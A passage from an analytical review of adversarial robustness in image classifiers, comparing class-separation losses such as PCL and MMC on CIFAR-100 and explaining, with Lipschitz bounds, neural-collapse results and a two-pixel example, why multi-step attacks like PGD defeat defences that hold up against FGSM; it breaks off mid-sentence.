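In another comparison in the paper, at a budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), PCL scores 49.1% under FGSM, 40.7% under MIM and 38.6% under PGD. The FGSM score is almost eight points lower than the 56.9% in the main table, which was measured at nearly twice the budget. A larger budget only adds options for the attacker, so true robust accuracy cannot rise with it. Accuracy under FGSM still can, because FGSM always takes its full step and may overshoot a nearby region of wrong answers. The networks may also differ between the two comparisons. The clean accuracy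 of 71.9% matches that of the PCL network without adversarial training, but Mustafa and colleagues followed another group's model settings for this comparison.

Another test used a less informed attacker, who computed the perturbations on a separate VGG-19 network and then showed the altered images to the PCL network. The PCL network's accuracy stayed between 62.8% and 65.3% under all five attacks, while the accuracy of the ResNet-110 trained with cross-entropy dropped to between 30.7% and 40.9%. A defender who had run only this test would have estimated the PCL network's accuracy under attack at above 60%, more than twice its accuracy under the white-box attack.

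The step size PGD used in the white-box attack is uncertain. The 2019 paper gives it as a tenth of the budget. In the extended version, Mustafa and colleagues give it as a quarter, which would make PGD a more demanding test, yet they print the same PGD results. Those results don't settle which step was used. On the cross-entropy network, PGD is much stronger than BIM at a budget of 0.03 (0.17% accuracy against 4.2%), as one would expect with the larger step, but weaker at 0.005 (26.6% against 21.6%).

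### Three more losses on the same network

The extended version adds three losses on ResNet-110, each applied at the same three depths as PCL. One is the centre loss, again combined with cross-entropy. The other two have no class centres and compare images with one another. The contrastive loss takes a pair of images with features $f_0$ and $f_1$. If they belong to the same class, the loss is $\frac{1}{2}\|f_0 - f_1\|^2$, which pulls them together. If they do not, it is $\frac{1}{2}\max(0,\, m - \|f_0 - f_1\|)^2$, which pushes them apart until their distance reaches a margin $m$. The triplet loss takes an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of a different class:

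$$L = \max(0,\; m + \|f_a - f_p\|^2 - \|f_a - f_n\|^2)$$

It is zero once the different-class image is farther away than the same-class one by the margin, measured in squared distance.

| Attack, with the main experiment's budget | Centre loss (%) | Contrastive loss (%) | Triplet loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| FGSM | 17.8 | 21.9 | 24.3 |
| BIM | 9.8 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| MIM | 8.9 | 13.5 | 15.9 |
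| PGD | 6.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| PGD as a share of FGSM | 34% | 41% | 37% |

These networks are weak under both FGSM and PGD, rather than strong under FGSM and collapsing only under PGD. With the centre loss, accuracy under FGSM is slightly below the 20.0% of cross-entropy, while in the first study it was 43.43% on ResNet-18. Under PGD the two studies' results are much closer, at 6.1% and 5.16%.

The last row also shows why the share of FGSM accuracy that survives PGD is a poor measure of robustness. The centre-loss network's share is 34% here and 12% on ResNet-18 in the first study, though its accuracy under PGD differs by only one point. The share is higher here because FGSM had already lowered its accuracy more. The share only compares accuracy under the two attacks, so a network that fails under both can still have a high share.

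Under PGD, accuracy with the contrastive loss falls from 24.5% on CIFAR-10 to 9.0% on CIFAR-100, and with the triplet loss from 25.5% to 9.1%, while PCL only falls from 27.2% to 25.9%. Mustafa and colleagues write that the other distance-based losses are comparable to PCL on CIFAR-10 and drop drastically on CIFAR-100, but this isn't true of the centre loss, which was already at 6.9% on CIFAR-10 and falls to 6.1%.

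They attribute PCL's advantage to its explicit push terms, and support this with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of the last-layer features for ten randomly chosen CIFAR-100 classes. The clusters look better separated with PCL than with the triplet loss. But t-SNE keeps neighbouring points together without preserving the distances between clusters, so the maps are weak evidence about the width of the gaps. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the contrastive and triplet networks had no final classification layer in training, and the paper does not explain which loss the attacker maximised against them.

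### MMC and its predecessors

Pang and colleagues trained the same network, ResNet-32, with five losses, which makes theirs the broadest controlled comparison of the losses with class centres. Their PGD attack had a budget of 8/255 and took 10 steps of 2/255. They ran targeted and untargeted versions and reported accuracy, not success rate, for each.

They also ran SPSA (Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation), an attack that evaluates the loss at randomly chosen images near the current one and uses those values to estimate which way to move. It never computes a gradient and needs no access to the network's weights.

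| Loss | Clean (%) | Targeted PGD (%) | Untargeted PGD (%) | Targeted SPSA (%) | Untargeted SPSA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.9 | ≤ 1 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Centre loss | 72.8 | ≤ 1 | 10.2 | 14.7 | 2.3 |
| MMLDA | 72.2 | ≤ 1 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 5.6 |
| L-GM | 71.3 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 22.8 | 7.6 |
| MMC | 71.9 | 23.9 | 23.4 | 33.4 | 15.8 |

Cross-entropy, centre loss and MMLDA all end at 1% or less in the targeted column. In the untargeted PGD column, each loss does a little better than the one above it, but most of that improvement disappears under targeted attack. An image that a targeted attack pushes into any wrong class is an adversarial example, so almost all of the images in MMLDA's 13.9% are ones that untargeted PGD failed to break but another attack could.

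The two losses that withstand targeted PGD show a similar pattern. For every loss in the table, untargeted SPSA leaves less accuracy than untargeted PGD, although SPSA has to estimate the gradients that PGD computes exactly. L-GM drops from 15.3% to 7.6% and MMC from 23.4% to 15.8%. An attacker with more information should not do worse, so the gradients were not leading PGD to adversarial examples that existed nearby. SPSA was also not at full strength, because it used only 128 random samples per estimate. When Pang and colleagues raised that number to 8,192 on CIFAR-10, the MMC network's accuracy under the untargeted attack fell from 57.0% to 37.0%. They did not repeat this on CIFAR-100.

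The attacks on MMC also used a different objective from those on the other four losses. Untargeted PGD and SPSA maximised the MMC loss itself, which is half the squared distance between the feature and its own class centre. The targeted versions minimised the squared distance to the target class's centre. An untargeted attack can raise the MMC loss without changing the network's answer. Suppose a feature starts at its own centre, 10 units from the origin, and the attack pushes it straight outwards to 20 units. The loss rises from 0 to 50, but the feature is still only 10 units from its own centre. With 100 classes, every other centre is more than 22 units away, so the network still gives the right answer. Attacking the training loss directly is nevertheless sensible in principle, and on a small MNIST network it worked better than attacking cross-entropy.

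In their appendix, Pang and colleagues describe the distance to the true centre as the best objective for lowering confidence in the true class. For causing a wrong answer, they prefer the distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the distance to the true one. Their C&W attack used this second objective, but their PGD attack did not.

They also extended the test of MMC to 50 steps, a doubled budget and a deeper network, ResNet-110:

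| Network and budget | Targeted, 10 steps (%) | Targeted, 50 steps (%) | Untargeted, 10 steps (%) | Untargeted, 50 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, 8/255 | 23.9 | 15.1 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| ResNet-110, 8/255 | 34.6 | 23.7 | 22.4 | 16.5 |
| ResNet-32, 16/255 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 16.7 | 15.7 |
| ResNet-110, 16/255 | 24.1 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 10.5 |

Another forty steps remove over a third of the accuracy that ResNet-32 still had under targeted PGD. At 8/255, this lowers the upper bound on its robust accuracy to 15.1%, slightly below the SPSA result.

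Pang and colleagues conclude from these results that greater depth helps MMC but not cross-entropy. In the first column, MMC's accuracy rises substantially, from 23.9% to 34.6%. But robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest figure in each row, and at 8/255 that figure rises only from 15.1% to 16.5%. Under untargeted PGD with 50 steps, the deeper network is less accurate than the shallow one. Depth seems mainly to have changed which version of the attack works better. The cross-entropy networks are at most 1% accurate under targeted PGD at either depth.

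### Why the three studies do not add up to a ranking

In the PGD figures, PCL (25.9%) is ahead of MMC (23.4%) and the centre loss is far behind, but the figures come from different studies and may not be comparable. We can check by comparing the results for cross-entropy and the centre loss, which appear in all three studies.

| Study | Network | Budget | PGD steps | Cross-entropy under PGD (%) | Centre loss under PGD (%) |
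|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.32 | 5.16 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | DenseNet-40 | Not stated | Not stated | 0.07 | 1.89 |
| Mustafa and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 0.03 | 10, each a tenth or a quarter of the budget | 0.17 | 6.1 |
| Pang and colleagues, untargeted | ResNet-32 | 8/255 | 10, each a quarter of the budget | 8.0 | 10.2 |

Plain cross-entropy, which includes no defence, ranges from 0.07% to 8.0%. The stated settings do not explain this range. If the extended paper's step size is right, the second and third studies ran almost the same PGD attack, with ten steps, each a quarter of a nearly identical budget. Network depth does not explain the range either, because cross-entropy still scores 7.5% on the ResNet-110 of Pang and colleagues. Differences in training or attack code must be responsible, and their effect is larger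 than the gap between PCL and MMC.

The defences are not directly comparable, because PCL acts at three depths and MMC only on the last feature. The attack on PCL maximised cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, whereas the attack on MMC maximised the distance to a centre. Mustafa and colleagues also attacked the combined PCL and cross-entropy loss, but report results only for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The third study has no FGSM results on CIFAR-100, so we cannot calculate what share of MMC's single-step accuracy remains under a multi-step attack.

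Pang and colleagues write that MMC improves robustness on CIFAR-100 more than earlier defences, including PCL, but they did not train a PCL network for the comparison. In the published results, PCL has the higher accuracy under untargeted PGD and gains more over its own cross-entropy baseline (25.7 points, against 15.4 for MMC). These results don't establish that PCL is the better loss either, because a ranking would require testing both losses on the same network under the same attacks.

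Each loss can be compared with the cross-entropy network from the same study. Every distance-based loss improves on that network's accuracy under untargeted PGD, usually by less than ten points. PCL gains more, as does MMC to a lesser degree, but both still lose about two thirds of their clean accuracy under ten PGD steps.

### What a hundred classes change

With 100 classes, there are 99 wrong answers instead of 9. An untargeted attacker can choose the nearest one, which in CIFAR-100 may well be one of the four other classes in the same group of similar objects. A targeted attacker has to reach one particular class, which may look nothing like the original. Pang and colleagues therefore expect that adding classes will make coarse untargeted attacks easier and subtle targeted attacks harder.

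Their C&W results support this. The figures below are the average Euclidean length of the smallest successful change the attack found, so a larger number means the network is harder to fool.

| Loss | Targeted, CIFAR-10 | Targeted, CIFAR-100 | Untargeted, CIFAR-10 | Untargeted, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.047 |
| Centre loss | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.048 |
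| MMLDA | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| L-GM | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.063 |
| MMC | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.085 |

Every targeted figure rises, and every untargeted figure falls by between a third and a half. The rise in the targeted figures is consistent with the near-zero accuracies under targeted PGD, because accuracy drops as soon as an image leaves its correct class, even though reaching the attack's chosen class takes a larger change.

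Accuracy under untargeted PGD is a less reliable guide to the effect. For MMC it falls from 36.0% on CIFAR-10 to 23.4% on CIFAR-100, as expected on a harder dataset. For cross-entropy it rises from 3.7% to 8.0%, although the C&W distances show that the network is not more robust on CIFAR-100. Untargeted SPSA reduces the cross-entropy network's accuracy to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on CIFAR-100, so it breaks most of the CIFAR-100 images that PGD failed to break.

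MMC's average untargeted C&W distance halves, from 0.17 on CIFAR-10 to 0.085 on CIFAR-100, even though its fixed class centres are only about 5% closer together with a hundred classes than with ten. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a change of 0.085 is less than half a brightness step per value. These distances are averages, so a minority of images may be much harder to fool.

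## Why does a wide gap between clusters fail to limit what a small perturbation can do?

The defences control distances between features, but the attacker's budget limits the distance between the original and perturbed images. A gap of 4 units in feature space is wide enough if the attacker can move a feature by only 1 unit, but not if the attacker can move it by 40. How far a feature moves depends on all the layers between the pixels and the feature, and a loss computed on clean images does not limit that movement.

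### What PCL's two propositions establish

Mustafa and colleagues come closest to spelling out how class separation should stop an attack. Write $f(x)$ for the feature of image $x$. Within the budget, the attacker can produce any feature in the set

$$\mathcal{P}_\epsilon(x) = \{\, f(x+\delta) : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \,\}$$

The first proposition is that less overlap between the sets of images from different classes means fewer successful attacks. Overlap is certainly bad for the defender, because if the attacker can reach the same feature from a cat image and a dog image, the network gives both the same answer and must be wrong about one.

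But an attack can succeed without any overlap. In the earlier example, the class centres are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest centre. The boundary between the first two classes is the vertical line halfway between their centres, where the first coordinate is 2. Suppose an image of the first class has the feature (1.5, 0), an image of the second has (5, 0), and the attacker can move either feature by 1 unit. The attacker can move the first feature across the boundary to (2.5, 0), even though the second can get no closer than (4, 0) and the sets of features the two images can reach are 1.5 units apart.

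The second proposition looks like a guarantee. It uses a distance $\lambda$ (unrelated to the loss weight of the same name), which is in effect the farthest the attacker can move any feature within the budget. According to the proposition, if the two closest samples of different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, there is a decision boundary that no perturbation within the budget can cross, because balls of radius $\lambda$ around the two features do not touch and so leave room for a boundary between them.

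If samples from different classes are more than $2\lambda$ apart, a robust boundary exists, since a rule that picks the class of the nearest sample would provide one. But the network's own boundary may lie elsewhere. In the example, the samples are 3.5 units apart and $2\lambda$ is 2, yet the attack succeeds. A guarantee for the actual network requires every feature to be more than $\lambda$ from that network's boundary.

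Even with that repair, the proposition's condition involves both the gap and $\lambda$, and PCL targets only the gap. Each term in the loss is a distance between a clean feature and a centre, or between two centres. None depends on a perturbed image, so training can widen the gap while $\lambda$ stays the same or grows. Mustafa and colleagues mention two earlier defences that restrict how much a network can amplify a change, but they add no such restriction to PCL.

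The CIFAR-100 results in "Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks" contradict its claim that maximal separation "ensures that an adversary can no longer fool the network" within the perturbation budget. PGD lowers the accuracy of the network trained with prototype conformity loss (PCL) from 71.9% to 25.9%. So for almost two thirds of the images that the network classifies correctly, a perturbation within the budget can move the features across the decision boundary.

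### From a distance in feature space to a distance in pixels

A theorem in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* by Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) supplies the missing link. The paper extends a shorter one by Khalid and Paaßen, *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, which has the same theorem. It splits the network into an embedding, which turns the image into a feature, and a classifier, which turns the feature into an answer. For a given image $x$, it requires two things:

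- The classifier gives the same answer for every feature within a distance $r$ of $f(x)$.
- The embedding is locally $L$-Lipschitz around $x$, which means that $\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$ for the other images $x'$.

The whole network then gives the same answer for every image within a distance $r/L$ of $x$.

The proof takes two steps. If $x'$ is within $r/L$ of $x$, then by the second condition its feature is at most $L \cdot r/L = r$ away from $f(x)$, so by the first condition the answer is the same. Khan and colleagues call the theorem "somewhat trivial", but its conditions are hard to meet. The limit $L$ has to hold for every image within the radius, including untested ones, and both conditions must measure feature distances in the same way. The theorem also guarantees only that the answer will not change, not that it is correct.

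PCL's second proposition lacks this $L$. A perturbation of length $s$ can move the feature by at most $Ls$, so an upper limit on $L$ is also an upper limit on $\lambda$.

For a network that picks the nearest centre, $r$ is easy to compute. The distance from a feature to the boundary between its own class $y$ and another class $j$ is

$$\frac{\|f - c_j\|^2 - \|f - c_y\|^2}{2\,\|c_j - c_y\|}$$

The feature (0, 3) from the earlier example is 3 units from its own centre and 5 from each of the others, so the formula puts the boundary (25 − 9)/8 = 2 units away. Khan and colleagues use a simpler quantity, the hypothesis margin, which is half the difference between the two distances, or (5 − 3)/2 = 1. It never exceeds the true distance to the boundary, so it is safe to use, but here it is only half that distance.

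$L$ relates Euclidean lengths, but the attacker's budget is a per-pixel limit, so the budget must be converted before the theorem applies. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$. The feature is 2 units from the boundary, so the theorem guarantees safety against the full budget only if $2/L \ge 1.74$, or $L \le 1.15$, which means the embedding can enlarge distances by at most about 15%.

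With $L = 50$, the guaranteed radius shrinks to 0.04. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.18/255, less than a fifth of one brightness step.

The centres of MMC leave more room. With 100 classes they are 14.2 units apart, so a feature on its centre is 7.1 units from the nearest boundary, and the theorem covers the full budget up to $L \approx 4.1$. The published C&W results suggest that the real network stretches distances far more than that. On CIFAR-100, the average change that fooled it had a length of 0.085. For a change of that length to push a feature across the boundary, the feature must move almost 12 times as far as the image if it starts 1 unit away, and about 84 times as far if it starts on its centre.

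The same relation holds for logits. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, distinguishes the class margin, which is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, from the input margin, which is the length of the smallest change to the image that alters the answer. It credits Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) with connecting the two. If the vector of logits is $L$-Lipschitz, a change of length $s$ can alter the difference between two logits by at most $\sqrt{2}\,Ls$, so a class margin of $m$ guarantees an input margin of at least $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$. In both versions, the guarantee is a separation divided by a sensitivity, so it depends on both.

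### A small guaranteed radius does not prove that an attack exists

A network with $L = 50$ may still be hard to fool, because $L$ is the largest stretch in any direction, and movement in that direction may not affect the predicted class. In the example, all three centres lie on the horizontal axis, so moving a feature vertically never changes which centre is nearest. If an embedding could stretch a change by 50 vertically but by only 0.5 horizontally, a perturbation of length 1.74 could move the feature 87 units up but at most 0.87 units sideways, well short of the boundary 2 units away. The image would be safe against the full budget, although the theorem guarantees a radius of only 0.04.

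A large $L$ may also come from a part of pixel space that contains no images. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proves, under an assumption about the data, that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The network's sensitivity only has to be low near the images.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this local sensitivity on CIFAR-10 in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They first checked how far apart the classes are in pixel space. Any two training images of different classes differ by at least 0.212 in at least one pixel value, which is 54 brightness steps and nearly seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031. Test images are just as far from training images of other classes, so the classes are well separated before any network processes them.

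Yang and colleagues then proved that this kind of separation makes a robust classifier possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. The classifier gives each class an output equal to the distance from the input to the nearest image of that class, divided by $r$, and picks the class with the lowest output. For an image from the data, the true class's output is 0 and every other output is at least 2. A change smaller than $r$ moves each output by less than 1, so the true class still has the lowest output. The classifier is robust because its outputs change slowly relative to the gap between them.

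Ordinary training produces nothing like it. To measure sensitivity, Yang and colleagues ran a ten-step search, similar to PGD, for the perturbation that changed the network's outputs most relative to the largest change in any pixel value. They averaged this ratio over the test images.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81 | 0.00 | 425.71 |
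| Gradient regularisation | 80.74 | 21.32 | 28.53 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51 | 43.51 | 26.23 |
| TRADES, weakest setting | 84.96 | 43.66 | 28.01 |
| TRADES, strongest setting | 84.46 | 48.58 | 13.05 |

Gradient regularisation penalises large gradients of the loss, and TRADES trains a network to give similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. The sensitivities are not comparable with the $L = 50$ of the example, because they sum the changes in all ten outputs and measure the perturbation by its largest pixel change.

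The network with ordinary training is about 33 times as sensitive as the most robust one, and PGD breaks it completely. But sensitivity alone does not determine robustness either. Gradient regularisation and the weakest TRADES setting give almost the same sensitivity, yet accuracy under PGD is twice as high with TRADES. Different gaps between outputs could explain the difference in accuracy, but Yang and colleagues do not report those gaps.

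### Doubling every distance changes the loss and nothing else

Suppose we take a network trained with PCL and double the class centres, along with the weights and offsets of the layer that produces the last feature. Every distance in feature space then doubles. PCL again falls from −6 to −12 in the three-centre example, so by the measure that training uses, the classes are much better separated.

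The feature that was 2 units from the boundary is now 4 units from it, but the same perturbation also moves it twice as far, because $L$ has doubled too. The guaranteed radius was $2/L$ and is now $4/(2L)$, which is the same. Each feature's nearest centre is also unchanged, so the new network classifies every image, clean or attacked, as the old one did, and any attack that worked on the old network works unchanged on the new one.

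If the final layer's weight vectors are half as long, they cancel the enlargement of the features, so the logits and the cross-entropy stay the same. The combined loss then falls by 6 for this image, although the network's outputs haven't changed. The same rescaling works at the inner layers where Mustafa and colleagues apply PCL, because the next layer can undo the enlargement.

In practice, several things stop features from growing forever. If the final layer does not shrink to compensate, larger features produce larger logits, which increase the cross-entropy loss on any training image that the network gets wrong. Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared size of the weights, limits growth more strongly. Doubling a layer's weights quadruples its penalty, whereas PCL falls only in proportion to the scale, so at some point further growth no longer reduces the total loss. Batch normalisation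 also limits feature size, up to a scale factor that the network usually learns, but Mustafa and colleagues list it only for the convolutional layers of their ResNet-110, not for the fully connected layer that produces the last feature. Growth also stops when training ends, after a set number of passes through the data.

All of these limit the size of the arrangement, but none of them raises the ratio of the gap to the sensitivity. MMC's fixed radius doesn't raise it either, because it does not constrain $L$.

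Lowering $L$ by shrinking the whole feature space also does not help, because the distances to the boundaries shrink too. Khan and colleagues make this point about their own method, which penalises a large $L$ during training.

Besides enlarging the arrangement of features, PCL changes its shape by pulling features towards their centres. But tightening a cluster does not always move its features farther from the boundary. Moving the feature in the example from (0, 3) to its centre at (0, 0) improves PCL from −6 to −8 but leaves the feature 2 units from the boundary.

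### Could tight clusters make the network less sensitive?

Defenders of class separation can reasonably reply that many different images in a tight cluster have almost the same feature, so the differences between those images must have little effect on it. If the network has learned to suppress these differences, it may suppress the attacker's changes too. $L$ would then fall as the clusters tightened, and the loss would limit $\lambda$ indirectly. *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) states more generally that more compact and better separated features improve robustness. PCL's large gain over cross-entropy under PGD on CIFAR-100 gives this view some support.

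However, a tight cluster constrains only the features of the training images, and an attacker can use other images. The differences between the 500 training images of a CIFAR-100 class span at most 499 of the 3,072 dimensions of pixel space. The cluster's tightness does not determine how the feature responds to changes in the other 2,573 or more dimensions. Even on the straight line between two images with identical features, the feature could move far away and come back. Networks do generalise beyond their training images, so low sensitivity might carry over to new directions, but this has to be tested by experiment.

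Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a close test of this in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. Cross-entropy does not require tight clusters, but very long training with it can produce them. After the network classifies every training image correctly, the features of each class keep shrinking towards a single point. The class averages, measured from their common centre, settle at equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles, the arrangement MMC prescribes in advance. This is called neural collapse, and earlier papers on it had claimed that it helps against adversarial attacks.

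Su and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 until they reached neural collapse, then attacked the training images using ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The networks misclassified every image. A targeted version, which tried to make the networks assign each image to the next class in the list, also succeeded every time. The attacked features pointed in almost the same direction as the centre of a wrong class, rather than scattering in the gaps between clusters. Su and colleagues call this movement "cluster leaping".

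Random noise had almost no effect on the same clusters. The noise had a standard deviation of 8/255 per pixel value, so its Euclidean length was typically about 1.74, the same length as the largest perturbation allowed to the attacker. A perturbation of that length in a random direction leaves the feature near its cluster's centre, but one in a well-chosen direction moves it across the whole gap. Features can therefore form tight clusters and be stable under noise, yet still be extremely sensitive in a few directions.

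These conditions favoured the defenders' argument, because the attacked images were the ones on which the collapse was complete. Such networks form looser clusters on test images. The experiment did not include networks trained with PCL or MMC, which might reduce sensitivity in some way that long training with cross-entropy does not. But it does show that tight, maximally separated clusters are not enough on their own to make a network robust. They are not necessary either, since networks trained with TRADES were robust even though, by the same measures, their features were roughly ten times further from collapse than those of adversarially trained networks.

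Su and colleagues also traced where the attack takes effect. They built simple classifiers from the class centres at each layer and tested them on the images that had fooled the full network. Classifiers from early layers still got about 40% right, but accuracy fell towards zero in later layers. The perturbation is small when it enters the network, and the later layers amplify it. The 40% does not measure robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the full network, not these classifiers.

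To make their case, defenders would need to measure two distances for each test image: how far its clean feature is from the network's decision boundary, and how far an attacker can move that feature within the budget. The ratio of the first to the second does not depend on the scale of the feature space. If it is clearly larger with PCL than with cross-entropy on the same architecture, PCL has reduced the network's sensitivity relative to the distance from the boundary. A raw value of $L$ would not be enough to show this, because doubling every distance in feature space also doubles $L$.

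The second distance is hard to measure. A search like the one by Yang and colleagues finds only a movement the attacker can achieve, so a low figure may mean that the search was weak. Proving that the distance is small requires an upper limit on $L$, and computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers. As the noise experiment shows, averages over random perturbations are no substitute for that limit.

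The limited evidence from training curves suggests that separating classes can make a network more sensitive. Khan and colleagues observed on MNIST that their penalty on sensitivity rose during the first five to ten passes through the data, while the classification loss fell. They interpret this as the network becoming more sensitive as it expands its feature space to separate the classes. Their networks used cross-entropy, so the observation may not carry over to PCL.

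The PCL paper offers only an illustration, plotting the features of one clean image and its PGD-attacked version for MNIST, and another such pair for CIFAR-10. In both plots, the attacked feature stays in the correct cluster. But the same defence kept 27.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD at a budget of 0.03, so most attacked features must have ended up outside the correct cluster.

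## Why do many small steps find what one large step misses?

On at least 31% of CIFAR-100 test images, PGD fools the PCL network and FGSM does not. The two attacks have the same budget and knowledge of the network, but FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image for the whole budget, whereas BIM, MIM and PGD compute a new gradient after every small step.

### When one gradient is enough

If the loss is exactly linear within the budget, its gradient is the same everywhere and FGSM takes the best possible step. BIM would repeat the same direction until it reached the same corner of the allowed box. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so its corner has the highest loss even if the loss is curved, as long as no sign changes anywhere in the box. A multi-step attack can beat FGSM only if some signs change.

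Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far a loss departs from linearity. Their local linearity measure is the largest error that the linear approximation makes within the budget:

$$\gamma(\epsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big|\, L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^\top \nabla_x L(x) \,\big|$$

Any perturbation $\delta$ within the budget therefore changes the loss by at most $|\delta^\top \nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma$. The first term is the size of the change predicted from the clean gradient, and $\gamma$ bounds the error in that prediction.

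Qin and colleagues calculated $\gamma$ for CIFAR-10 networks trained on PGD-attacked images with a budget of 8/255. It was around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when training used four or more. A cross-entropy above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ guarantees a wrong answer among ten classes, so an error of 10 is large enough to hide an adversarial example completely. The true values may be higher, because the 50-step search used to find the worst error can miss it.

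### A two-pixel example

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the difference. An image has two pixel values, and the attacker may change each by up to 1. Call the changes $a$ and $b$. The attacker's score is

$$J = a + 0.2b - 1.5ab$$

and the network misclassifies the image when $J$ exceeds 1. The last term makes the pixels interact: raising either one alone increases the score, but raising both by a large amount lowers it.

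At the clean image, where $a = b = 0$, the gradient is (1, 0.2). Both components are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget, to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a score of 1.2 there, which would fool the network, but the actual score is −0.3, so the attack fails.

BIM with steps of 0.25 starts in the same direction but soon turns:

| Step | Position $(a, b)$ | Score $J$ | Gradient at this position |
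|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.21 | (0.625, −0.175) |
| 2 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | (1, −0.55) |
| 3 | (0.75, −0.25) | 0.98 | (1.375, −0.925) |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 1.65 | (1.75, −1.3) |

The second component of the gradient is $0.2 - 1.5a$, which turns negative once $a$ passes about 0.13. BIM therefore lowers $b$ from the second step on while still raising $a$, and at the fourth step the network misclassifies the input.

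FGSM would still fail with a smaller step. Along its diagonal the score is $1.2t - 1.5t^2$, which peaks at 0.24 when $t = 0.4$ and then falls. FGSM overshoots that peak, but stopping there would still leave the score far below 1, because the direction itself is wrong for a change of this size.

Both problems occur in real networks. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. Under the linear approximation, such a perturbation lowers the loss, so FGSM would not produce it. They also found that larger perturbations aligned less well with the clean gradient. At small budgets, the loss was often linear enough for FGSM to come close to PGD.

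Dong and colleagues varied the budget from 1/255 to 40/255 on Inception v3. BIM soon reached a success rate of 100% and stayed there, but FGSM became less successful at large budgets. They attribute the decline to the linear assumption failing over longer distances.

The overshoot is easiest to see by following the loss along the gradient direction. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) did this on CIFAR-10. In an ordinary network, the loss rose quickly and stayed high. In networks that had learned to resist attack, it rose much more slowly. In some networks trained on single-step attacks, it rose sharply close to the image and then dropped again, so a full FGSM step landed beyond the peak. One of these networks was 71% accurate on clean images, 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 0% under PGD. FGSM moved some misclassified images into regions where the network classified them correctly.

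### Curvature can also bring the boundary closer

Curvature describes how quickly the gradient changes as the image changes. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) calculates it from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For a CIFAR image, the Hessian has 3,072 eigenvalues, each giving the curvature in one direction. The loss bends upwards in a direction if the eigenvalue is positive, bends downwards if it is negative, and is straight if it is zero.

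Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces joined at edges, so second derivatives at a single point can miss the bends between the pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared gradients at points a short distance apart, which is also more relevant to an attack that moves through the surrounding space.

In the two-pixel example, the eigenvalues are 1.5 and −1.5. The score curves upwards along (1, −1), the direction BIM turns towards, and downwards along (1, 1), the direction FGSM follows.

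Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it for another 20 passes on attacked images. On average over 100 test images, this greatly reduced the curvature. They attacked both versions with a budget of 4/255:

| Network | FGSM (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After training on attacked images | 61.0 | 57.2 | 56.9 |

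In the second network, 20 steps of PGD lower accuracy by only about four points more than a single FGSM step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute this small gap to the low curvature of the loss. When the loss is closer to linear, its gradient changes less between steps, so the later steps have less to correct.

The original network has no defence, yet it still classifies 38% of the test images correctly under FGSM. Gomes measured 43% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 on another undefended ResNet-18, and PGD reduced it to zero. Ordinary training can therefore produce a wide gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy, just as training to separate classes can. A defence that scores 40% under FGSM may have added very little.

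Curvature is not simply an obstacle that protects the image from attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function and derive limits on the shortest successful perturbation, $r^*$. Let $g$ be the gradient at the clean image, $c$ the amount by which the loss must rise before the answer changes, and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue. Then

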